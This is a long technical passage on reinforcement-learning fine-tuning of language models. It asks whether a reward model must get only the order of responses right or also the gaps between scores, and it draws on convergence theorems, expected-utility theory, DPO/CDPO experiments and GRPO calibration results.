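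Example 3 does not meet the repaired condition, yet training succeeds there. Only the best and worst actions use the first feature, and every update lowers its weight, which raises the best action's logit and lowers the worst's. The repaired condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The order condition isn't necessary either. Mei and colleagues give an example with six actions whose reward order the features can't reproduce, and the ordinary gradient still reached the best action in their simulation. Nobody has found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

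These conditions are still needed when the spacing between rewards is right. In another of Mei and colleagues' examples, the features can reproduce rewards of 4, 2 and −2 exactly, so the approximation error is zero. The ordinary gradient still fails from a starting policy that picks the best action about once in 65,000 tries. The natural gradient succeeds because, with zero error, the projected rewards equal the actual rewards.

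### What has to be in order

The correctly ordered scores in these theorems are ones that the features could express, while training itself uses the true rewards.

Lin and colleagues' theorem for the ordinary gradient also extends to proxies. Its conditions depend only on the order of the rewards, so features that meet them for r also meet them for any s that ranks the actions the same way. Training on the proxy s therefore ends at the action that is best under both. Only the limit on the step size depends on how large the scores are. This result is the strongest formal support for the view that ranking is enough, though it concerns only where training ends.

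The same step fails for the natural gradient, because the projection depends on the gaps between rewards. With the features of Example 3 and true rewards of 9, 2, 1 and 0, the projected rewards are 1.8, 1.2, −0.6 and −3.6, so training on the true rewards leads to the best action. Proxy rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 rank every action correctly, but training on them ends at the second action, as the table shows. The policy then earns a true reward of 2 instead of 9.

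Part of this effect is a quirk of the setup. The fit has no constant term, so even subtracting 8 from every score in the proxy would put the best action back on top, although a constant shift leaves all advantages unchanged. Adding a constant term to the fit removes the quirk, but the spacing still matters:

| Rewards | Fitted values with a constant term | Action on top |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | 8.6, 8.2, 7.4, 5.8 | Best |
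| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 8.2, 9.9, 2.8, −0.9 | Second |

The wide gap between the second and third actions in the lower row makes the second weight much lower, and this raises the second action most because its feature is the largest. The full natural gradient also weights each action by its current probability, so its fit changes during training. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, the first update is exactly the fit in this table.

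A model with few features can't fit every reward exactly, and a least-squares fit gives larger gaps more weight. The problem never appeared with a tabular policy because it fits every reward exactly.

### Sampled actions and larger steps

Every update so far has used exact gradients, but in practice an algorithm has only the scores of the actions it samples. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that in bandits, which are problems with a single decision, the ordinary gradient still brings a tabular policy to the best action if the step size is constant and small enough. The step size doesn't have to shrink because the noise in the updates fades as progress slows. No action's probability falls faster than in proportion to 1/t, so the policy never stops sampling any action.

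*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size η. Sampling action a changes its logit by η(1 − π(a)) times the observed reward. As π(a) approaches one, this change approaches zero, so π(a) can't rise quickly enough for the policy to stop sampling the other actions.

The natural gradient has no such brake. *Small steps no more* describes how, with sampling, it can settle permanently on a poor action even in the tabular case. Suppose that two actions always pay 1 and 0.5, and that the policy starts with equal probabilities and a step size of 1. A simple sampled version, without a baseline, divides the observed reward by the chosen action's probability and adds the result to that action's logit. If the policy picks the worse action three times in a row, that action's probability climbs from 50% to 73%, 84% and 91%. The chance that the policy picks only the worse action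 from the start, forever, is about 24%. The scores here are the true rewards, so neither their order nor their spacing causes the failure. The covariance inequality's guarantee applies to the exact natural gradient, and careless sampling can break it.

Lin and colleagues extend the results for sampled ordinary gradients to policies with features. Under their condition on the features, the policy reaches the best action with probability one at any constant step size. Large steps, though, may make the expected reward oscillate or plateau for a long time. With small steps, the shortfall in expected reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, but in the worst case training can take exponentially long.

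These results also apply to a proxy whose average scores are in the right order, because the theorems hold for any set of average rewards without ties. Excluding ties matters for language models because a checker that marks answers right or wrong gives many responses the same score. Both teams believe their results would hold with ties, but neither has proved it.

The theorems also assume a single decision and no KL penalty. Treating a complete response as one action satisfies the first assumption. In a task with several decisions, the value of an action depends on what the policy does later, so the order of the values can change during training. Mei and colleagues sketch why features that reproduce the order under the best policy might move nearby policies toward it, but they have no proof for an arbitrary starting policy. Lin and colleagues leave tasks with several decisions, as well as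 neural networks, to future work.

A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts and responses, so an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the scores, so correct order within each prompt is not enough to determine it.

### Order consistency as a goal for reward models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply the idea to the design of reward models. Developers usually train these with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response i to response j at

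1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

To predict these probabilities well, a reward model has to learn the gaps between scores, because the gap determines how often people prefer one response to the other. For optimization, however, Sun and colleagues argue that it is enough to learn the true reward up to a monotone transformation, which "won't affect optimization results". They call this goal order consistency, which means that the reward model should put any two responses in the same order as the true reward does, even if the responses answer different prompts.

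They make this claim for sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits. Sampling-based optimization includes best-of-N selection, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, much like a language model answering a prompt. They offer no separate proof for policy gradients. For contextual bandits, the theorems above support their claim about where training ends, provided that the policy is tabular or its features meet the right conditions. Their broader statement about optimization results goes further than the theorems support, because the gaps between rewards affect the path training takes and can decide the outcome under a natural gradient.

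If only the order of rewards matters, reward models can be trained more simply. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's logit as the reward. They compared this with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models and labels from existing reward models instead of human annotators. The classifiers generally performed better and were more robust to wrong labels, but Bradley–Terry performed better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The team evaluated every reward model by best-of-N selection because running PPO for each setup would have taken too much compute. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the experiments can't show whether order is enough for policy-gradient training.

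Learning the order from imperfect labels is difficult. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a reward model that agrees with the annotations also agrees with the true reward. If the model matches 99.75% of the annotations, and annotators are right more than 97% of the time on all but 5% of pairs, the bound guarantees the correct order for only 70% of pairs. The model may do much better than that, but the covariance inequality requires every pair to be in the correct order.

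## The case that spacing is part of the goal

The convergence theorems describe training that can end at the best action for a prompt. A real model often can't give the best answer to every prompt, because changing its weights to improve one answer can make another worse, so its developers have to accept worse answers to some prompts in exchange for better answers to others. People who hold that spacing is part of the goal argue that the gaps between scores determine which of these trade-offs are worth accepting. If the gaps are wrong, longer training only moves the policy further toward the wrong trade-offs.

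### Gaps as preferences between lotteries

The argument rests on a theorem about lotteries that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a fixed probability. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, where each outcome is a history, the sequence of observations and actions that an agent goes through. A policy and its environment together give each history a probability, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. When a language model answers one prompt, the outcomes are its possible responses.

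The theorem assumes that a person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

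Preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the person prefers. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes.

Continuity lets us assign numerical utilities to the responses. If the best response has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the middle response's utility is the probability of getting the best response that would make a gamble between the best and worst exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. In the earlier example, this probability was 90% under the true rewards and 10% under the proxy. Two people who rank the three responses identically can differ this much, and they then want different things from a policy that can't always give the best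 response.

Bowling and colleagues show how to state the size of a gap without numbers. The gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D exactly when a coin toss between A and D is as good as a coin toss between B and C. (This follows from rearranging u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D) as u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C) and halving both sides.) Gap sizes are therefore also facts about order, specifically the order of lotteries.

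Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that ranking policies correctly is a demanding requirement. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. Two reward functions avoid this over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them values all policies equally. Opposite rankings can occur even among nearly optimal policies. In the three-response example, suppose one policy gives the best response 95% of the time and the middle one otherwise, while a second gives the best response 97% of the time and the worst one otherwise. The first policy scores higher than the second under the true rewards (0.995 to 0.97) but lower under the proxy (0.955 to 0.97).

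Training can still end well when such a pair exists. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they make no assumptions about the path training takes. If a policy can learn to give the best response every time, doing so is optimal under any correctly ordered scores. A monotone change to the scores alters which policy is best only when something prevents the policy from learning to do this.

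Their example of a cleaning robot shows how this can happen. The true rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Changing the proxy to 1, 1.1 and 1.2 puts the rooms in the right order. A robot with time for the whole house should clean all three rooms under either reward. If it has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, but not both, cleaning the kitchen earns more true reward (3 versus 2.5), while cleaning the other two earns more proxy reward (2.1 versus 1.2).

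### One brevity setting for three prompts

Shared weights can restrict a language model in the same way. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, which sets the probability p of giving a brief answer instead of a thorough one, and p is the same for every prompt. One prompt asks for the dosage of a medicine, and two are casual questions. On the dosage question, a brief answer earns 10 less reward than a thorough one because it leaves out a warning. On each casual question, it earns 1 more.

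Compared with always answering thoroughly, the total reward changes by

−10p + p + p = −8p.

Now replace the true gaps with win-or-lose labels, which give the better answer on each prompt a lead of 1. The total becomes

−p + p + p = +p.

If p is a logistic function of the parameter, the policy gradient is −8p(1 − p) under the true gaps and p(1 − p) under the labels. The true gaps therefore push the model toward thorough answers on every prompt, while the labels push it toward brief ones. Training on the labels ends at the worst policy available, even though they rank the two answers correctly on all three prompts.

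Separate parameters for each prompt would remove the conflict. Each gradient would then depend only on its own prompt's gap, and the labels have the right sign for all three gaps.

| Policy | Dosage question | Two casual questions | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parameter, trained on true gaps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared parameter, trained on labels | −10 | +2 | −8 |
| Separate parameters, trained on either | 0 | +2 | +2 |

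Unlike in the single-prompt case, spacing matters here even when each prompt has only two different scores, because the score gaps on different prompts have opposing effects on the same parameter.

Whether the labels lead to the wrong choice depends on the share of prompts that are dosage questions. If it is less than one in eleven, brief answers are better overall even under the true gaps. If it is more than half, the labels favor thorough answers too. Between those two points, the labels favor brief answers even though thorough answers are better overall.

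Real networks have billions of parameters, so the conflict should be milder than in this example. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, looked for it during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 held-out comparisons fell, but 27% of them had a higher loss than at the start. This is consistent with training improving some answers at the expense of others. It could also come from overfitting, or from labels that contradict one another, which more parameters would not fix.

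Theorists often assume that there is no conflict between prompts. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyze one prompt at a time, which they say amounts to assuming that the policy can adopt the best distribution of responses for each prompt separately.

### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum turn the conflict between prompts into a general result. They assume that a developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the four axioms. One response to a prompt is better than another if swapping it in would improve any model. A training method receives a dataset of such comparisons and a set of feasible models, then picks a model from that set. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the pretrained model.

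There is a short proof that no method using only comparisons can pick the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

1. Let the feasible set contain just two models, A and B, which differ on two prompts. A has the better response on one prompt and B on the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which response is better for every prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B.
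3. Both developers produce the same comparisons, so any method picks the same model for both.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

In the brevity example, the second developer could rate a brief dosage answer as worse by only 1. Neither more comparisons nor a better algorithm would help, so the theorem covers policy gradients as well as DPO.

The proof depends on a limited feasible set. If the set also included a third model that gave the better response on each prompt, both developers would prefer it, and the comparisons alone would be enough to identify it. The proof also assumes that a developer always answers the same comparison the same way. Real people sometimes vary, and how often they give each answer can carry some information about the gaps. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not estimate how often comparisons lead to the wrong model.

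A companion theorem establishes which changes to the scores are harmless. Under the four axioms, the value of a model π is a sum over all prompts x and responses y,

Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y).

Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all models the same way if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some constant b(x) for each prompt. The constants are free because every model answers every prompt. Adding 5 to every response to one prompt adds 5 to every model's total. But the scale a has to be the same for all prompts. Dividing only the dosage scores by ten turns −10 + 2 into −1 + 2 and reverses the choice of model.

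This shows a weakness in order consistency, which Sun, Shen and Ton set as the goal for reward models. Their goal also covers the order of responses to different prompts, but that order is irrelevant to the choice between models because the constants b(x) can change it arbitrarily. The gaps need to share a scale across prompts, and order consistency does not guarantee that.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

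Developers collect comparisons because people find it hard to put a number on a response. Whitfill and Slocum try to get around this by asking labelers to value the gap between two responses in a familiar unit, money. The labelers stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. An ordinary rating scale would not measure that gap, because a response that scores 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one that scores 1.

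Five labelers made more than 25,000 of these judgments on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer. In one high-value pair (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?". In a low-value pair (0.13), both responses explained "nuclear family" accurately, and one was more formal.

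Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward function fitted by least squares to judgments on every prompt and every pair of responses would lead to the most preferred feasible model, whatever the preference. They assume that the payments labelers state equal their true gaps in utility and that every dollar is worth the same to a labeler.

The payments labelers actually stated are less reliable. They were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. When several labelers judged the same small set of examples, they agreed only about 67% of the time. The dataset also combines judgments in dollars with judgments in multiples of a reference improvement.

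To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They justify this with their uniqueness theorem, which allows scores to be multiplied by any positive constant. But the constant must be the same for every prompt, and each training example comes from one labeler. A labeler who got many dosage questions would have large amounts and a large standard deviation, so the division would shrink the gaps that matter most. The method is safe only if all labelers see a similar mix of prompts and care about them to a similar degree.

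### Three experiments with stated payments

To use the payments, Whitfill and Slocum modify DPO. Standard DPO gives each response an implicit reward,

h(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π_ref is the starting model and β is a constant that controls how far the policy moves from it. For each pair, DPO raises h(better) − h(worse), with no information about how large the difference ought to be. The modified version, CDPO, minimizes

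(h(better) − h(worse) − w)²,

where w is the stated payment.

The first experiment is close to the brevity example. Two models differed on only three prompts, and training adjusted one parameter, which set each model's weight in a mixture. Labelers gave comparisons and payments for each prompt and also judged which model was better overall. CDPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO.

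The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 91.67% of these and DPO in 33.33%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeler is indifferent. Without these ties, CDPO was right in 32 cases and DPO in 4. This is the most direct evidence that gaps help to choose between models, but it also shows that comparisons alone usually suffice, even with one parameter for three prompts. CDPO's advantage may be somewhat inflated, since Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising.

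In the second experiment, a reward model scored pairs of responses from a large public dataset in place of human labelers. CDPO received the exact gap between the two scores, while DPO received only its sign. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with CDPO gained 50% more reward over the starting model than one trained with DPO, and CDPO had gained more reward after 2,000 steps than DPO had after more than 14,000. CDPO's advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. These conditions favored CDPO because the same reward model supplied the gaps and graded the results, so there was no measurement error. Whitfill and Slocum had also fine-tuned that reward model on their payment data.

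The third experiment used the human payments to train the same Mistral model. Most of the measures record how often the trained model's implicit reward ranks a held-out pair correctly. Guessing would score 50% on the unweighted measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

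| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the argument predicts, CDPO ranks about as many pairs correctly as DPO but does better on the ones that matter more, and gives up some accuracy on style. The evidence is weak, though. Both methods are barely better than guessing on the first measure, and both lose at least 94% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for this experiment. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they could come from very few pairs.

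The evidence from changing β is also mixed. CDPO led on the payment-weighted measure at all three values, by 28 points at β = 0.01, 4 points at 0.1 and 5 points at 0.25. But at 0.25 both methods ranked only 34% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

None of these experiments used a policy gradient. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the model never samples a response and receives a score for it, and there are no advantages whose signs could flip. Whitfill and Slocum chose DPO because it takes less computing power than RLHF. Policy-gradient training would also compare payments with inferred gaps instead of no gaps, because a reward model trained on comparisons still outputs gaps.

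The experiments also change the payments and the loss together. CDPO's squared loss is lowest when a gap reaches its target, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A run with the squared loss and the same payment for every pair would separate the two effects, but Whitfill and Slocum don't report one.

### Other measures of strength

Meta had already tried using the strength of preferences in Llama 2. Annotators rated how much better the preferred response was, and the reward model had to separate clearly different pairs by a larger margin. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that this improved accuracy on those pairs and pushed scores toward the extremes. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This is evidence against collecting strength ratings to improve rankings. It is weaker evidence about trade-offs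 between prompts, since a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have the wrong gaps between scores.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a method that learns from the data how large a gap each rating stands for, instead of using margins set by hand. The paper reports that this method matches or beats earlier ones.

Another approach is to infer the strength of a preference from behavior. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but response times also depend on the person and the task's complexity. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as the judgments of one annotator, and uses only the order of the times. In simulations, this method matched a standard reward model with 61–83% of the data.

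Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring spacing by the correlation between the true and predicted gap sizes in randomly drawn pairs of items. In the three-response example, this correlation is about 0.31, where 1 would be ideal, even though ranking accuracy is 100%. Calculating it exactly requires the true utilities, which real datasets don't contain.

They argue that strength is essential when outcomes are uncertain, but concede that in deterministic tasks the best policy depends only on the order of the returns. That concession is correct for a task that stands alone. In the brevity example, however, the outcomes are deterministic and the order of the answers to each prompt is still not enough.

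### When people disagree

Whitfill and Slocum set aside disagreement between people by treating the developer's preferences as the goal. If the goal is to serve users on average, the same arithmetic applies to people instead of prompts. Suppose three users ask the same question, and a brief answer lowers one user's utility by 10 and raises that of the other two by 1 each. The brief answer wins the vote two to one but lowers average utility. Separate parameters for each prompt don't help, because all three users have the same prompt.

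Gölz and colleagues measure how much comparisons can cost in this setting. They put each user's utilities between 0 and 1 and let a user prefer x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and a larger β makes choices less random. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) If each user contributes one comparison, then for any training method there is a population in which the best policy has at least

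(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the average utility of the policy that the method finds. At β = 5 that is about 2.5 times, even with unlimited data.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding response times makes it possible to recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. The proof assumes a standard psychological model of decisions, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold that is the same for everyone. The paper tests the method on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later rewards, but not on judgments of language model responses, for which standard datasets don't record response times.

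People with a stake in the result also have an incentive to exaggerate the magnitudes they report, because a user who reports a loss of 100 instead of 10 gets more influence over an average. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) remove this incentive in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by reducing each person's report to a vote for one of two responses on each query. Nobody can then gain by misreporting, but under majority rule the brief answer wins again in the example with three users. Hired labelers have less reason to exaggerate than users do.

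*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often reflect no genuine preference, and that developers should check this before refining how they combine the data. The objection applies to comparisons as well as payments, but someone with no settled opinion will find it harder to name a payment than to make a comparison. Unlike Whitfill and Slocum, *GOPO* (2026) uses ranks in the policy update, so training does not depend on the reward model's magnitudes.

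### Goals that do not fit on one scale

The expected-utility argument depends on its axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent a goal that includes incomparable values. Someone who can neither rank justice against mercy nor call them equally good violates the completeness axiom, so there is no correct gap between the two for a reward model to learn.

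A developer might also reject continuity and hold that no number of pleasantly brief answers could make up for even a small added risk of a dosage error. Such preferences are lexicographic, meaning that brevity matters only between options with the same risk of a dosage error. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for lexicographic preferences, but counts reliable comparisons between suboptimal policies as an advantage of expected utility. A lexicographic developer would choose thorough answers in the brevity example without having to say whether the penalty for a dosage error is 10 or 1,000. But that developer still has to specify that dosage errors take priority over style, and comparisons between two answers to the same prompt don't contain that information either.

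## Random outcomes: ranking results is not ranking actions

The conflict in the brevity example disappears when each prompt has its own parameters. But the gaps between scores still matter when an action's result is random. An evaluator can rank every result correctly and yet rank the actions wrongly, as the earlier example of squared scores showed.

### A gamble that usually pays

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions. Action A yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. Action B always yields 0. An evaluator looks only at results and ranks them correctly, with 1 above 0 and 0 above −100.

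Training compares one sample of A with one sample of B and gives +2 to the better result and −2 to the worse. A wins nine comparisons in ten, so its average score is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = +1.6,

and B's is −1.6. (If both samples are the same action, the two pushes cancel.) A policy gradient on these scores settles on A and loses 9.1 per choice compared with B. Raw rewards would push the policy the other way. They also favor A in nine pairs out of ten, but only by 1, and in the tenth they favor B by 100.

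GRPO can make the same mistake with the true rewards, since standardizing a group of two amounts to ranking it. Increasing the group size helps only gradually. If half the samples are A and half are B, A's average standardized score is +0.70 in groups of four, +0.27 in groups of 16, and roughly zero in groups of 32. Only groups larger than 32 favor B. Small groups favor A because every sample of A scores +1 in a group without a disaster, while a single −100 inflates the standard deviation GRPO divides by, which shrinks its own negative score.

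### Averaging before ranking

The mistake comes from ranking first and averaging afterward. If the evaluator runs each action many times, averages the rewards and then ranks the averages, B ranks higher and gets the +2.

The averages needn't be precise for training to favor B. With up to 100 runs, A's average is positive only if no run ends in disaster. The probability of that is 0.9ⁿ for n runs, which is 53% for six runs and 48% for seven, so from seven runs on, training favors B more often than not. With 44 runs, A comes out ahead only 1% of the time.

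An evaluator who ranks actions by expected value avoids this problem. Each action then has one fixed score, the scores are in the right order, and the covariance inequality applies as before. Training doesn't need the relative sizes of the gain and the loss, but only because the evaluator has already used them, along with the probability of each result, to rank the actions. If the bad result were −8 instead of −100, A would have an expected reward of +0.1 and would be the better choice. The ranking of the results and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which action is better, which is a small example of the expected-utility theorem.

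Human annotators rank actions when they read two investment tips and judge which is wiser, but they rank results when they judge the tips by how the investments turned out. In the second case, they would prefer the tip that works like action A in nine comparisons out of ten, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those judgments would put A ahead of B by ln 9, or about 2.2. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes the same effect whenever the data omit something that influenced the judgments. Learning from comparisons in effect converts each utility into something like its rank before averaging, so very good and very bad results count for too little.

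Some researchers rank results on purpose. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) considers a character in a platform game who can jump a gap or stand still. Jumping usually brings progress but sometimes death, and the algorithm jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more often than it turns out worse. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly values an action by the probability that it gets a better-ranked result than a random alternative. Designers often make up numerical rewards, and a made-up penalty for death can be badly wrong, which is a fair reason to try these methods. But counting wins still sets a penalty implicitly. With one safe action and one gamble, it leads to the same choice as treating a death as exactly as bad as a successful jump is good.

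A comparison can also report the difference between the two rewards. A's reward minus B's averages −9.1, so A ranks below B whether we compare before or after averaging. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) states the general result that a policy is optimal under such comparisons if and only if it maximizes average reward.

### Three dice with no best action

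A ranking of results can also fail to produce any ranking of actions. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) gives an example that works like three dice, each with three equally likely faces.

| Die | Faces | Mean | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Second, with probability 5/9 |
| Second | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | Third, with probability 5/9 |
| Third | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | First, with probability 5/9 |

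In the first row, 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, and 9 beats all three faces, which makes five wins in nine. Although the numbers on the faces have a consistent order, the dice do not, because each die loses to one of the others more often than it beats it.

Now suppose that a policy chooses which die to roll and that training scores each roll by its rank among other rolls from the same policy. With evenly spaced ranks, a die's average score depends on how often it beats the dice that the policy currently rolls. If the score is the probability of winning minus one half, the advantages are

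A(first) = (π(second) − π(third)) / 18,
A(second) = (π(third) − π(first)) / 18,
A(third) = (π(first) − π(second)) / 18.

When a policy mostly rolls the first die, the third has a positive advantage. As the policy shifts to the third, the second gains a positive advantage, and then the first does again. Under the natural policy gradient with very small steps, these advantages are the growth rates of the three probabilities. They add up to zero, so the product of the probabilities stays constant, and the policy circles around equal probabilities without getting closer. With larger steps, the product shrinks, so the circles widen and the policy rolls almost only one die for long stretches.

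The dice have the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, where several teams have studied this behavior. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a broad class of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games keeps returning close to its starting point. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) also finds cycles for a type of policy gradient, although the policy's average over time converges to the balanced mixture. In *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020), ordinary gradient training of two softmax policies diverged, while a method that anticipates the opponent's response settled on playing each move with probability one third.

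Munos and colleagues aim for the balanced mixture, which is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Their algorithm compares responses with those of a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The algorithm provably converges, but to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty.

The circling is harmless for these dice because every die has an expected reward of 5. Replacing the 9 on the first die with 90 changes no rank, so training behaves exactly as before. But a policy that always rolled the first die would now earn 32 on average, while one that rolls each die equally often earns 14.

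Unevenly spaced ranks can break the cycle, but then which dice training favors depends on the spacing the designer chooses. Suppose training rolls each die once and rewards only the highest number. The third die wins 7 times in 27 and each of the others wins 10 times, so training moves away from the third die. If training instead penalizes only the lowest number, the third die does best, because it comes last 7 times in 27 and each of the others comes last 10 times.

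Average differences in reward don't produce cycles. The average difference between any two of the original dice is zero, and once the 9 becomes 90, the first die averages 27 more than each of the others.

### Overconfident forecasts

The best experimental evidence that this matters for language models comes from probability forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, train models to state the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. If the model states the probability p̂, its reward is log p̂ when the answer is yes and log(1 − p̂) when it is no. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster maximizes the expected score by stating the true probability.

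The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was a table that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. This setup is very close to the tabular policies in the theorems.

The second used real biological data. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given cell trait. The answers came from a large screen that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to target about 2,000 genes. The test covered genes the model had not seen in training.

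Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. They measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of yes answers.

| | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
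|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the synthetic experiment, GRPO ended at 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and at 0.01 for every category below. This explains the size of the error, because true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be about 0.24 away, on average, from the nearer of these two values.

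Accuracy doesn't reflect the damage because it counts only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%. GRPO also made the forecasts worse at separating likely cases from less likely ones. In the synthetic experiment, a random yes question got a higher forecast than a random no question 75% of the time with GRPO and 82% with the other methods. In the CRISPR experiment, the figures were 69% and 72%.

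The timing of the tests makes the CRISPR comparison harsher on GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested the other three methods at their best point on validation data, which was the same point for all three. They tested GRPO there too, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier, because they wanted to know where it converges. GRPO's error at that point was 0.292, and stopping early would probably have given a smaller one.

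### How standardization rewards overconfidence

Suppose that the true probability is 70% and that a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. GRPO scores both against the same answer.

| | Answer is yes (70%) | Answer is no (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Log score of 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Standardized score of 0.7 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Standardized score of 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

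As in the earlier gamble, the bold forecast wins a little most of the time and occasionally loses a lot. Standardization keeps the order within each column but makes the small and large gaps equal, so the bold forecast scores higher on average.

In larger groups, standardization also preserves the relative spacing within each group, and the problem is subtler. Bereket and Leskovec's derivation goes as follows.

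1. If the answer is yes, the forecasts in a group get scores with some mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. If it is no, the mean and standard deviation are μ₀ and σ₀.
2. Subtracting the mean alone gives a forecast p̂ an average advantage of p(log p̂ − μ₁) + (1 − p)(log(1 − p̂) − μ₀), where p is the true probability. Apart from a constant factor slightly below one, this is the correct advantage.
3. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights on the two terms from p and 1 − p to about p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀.
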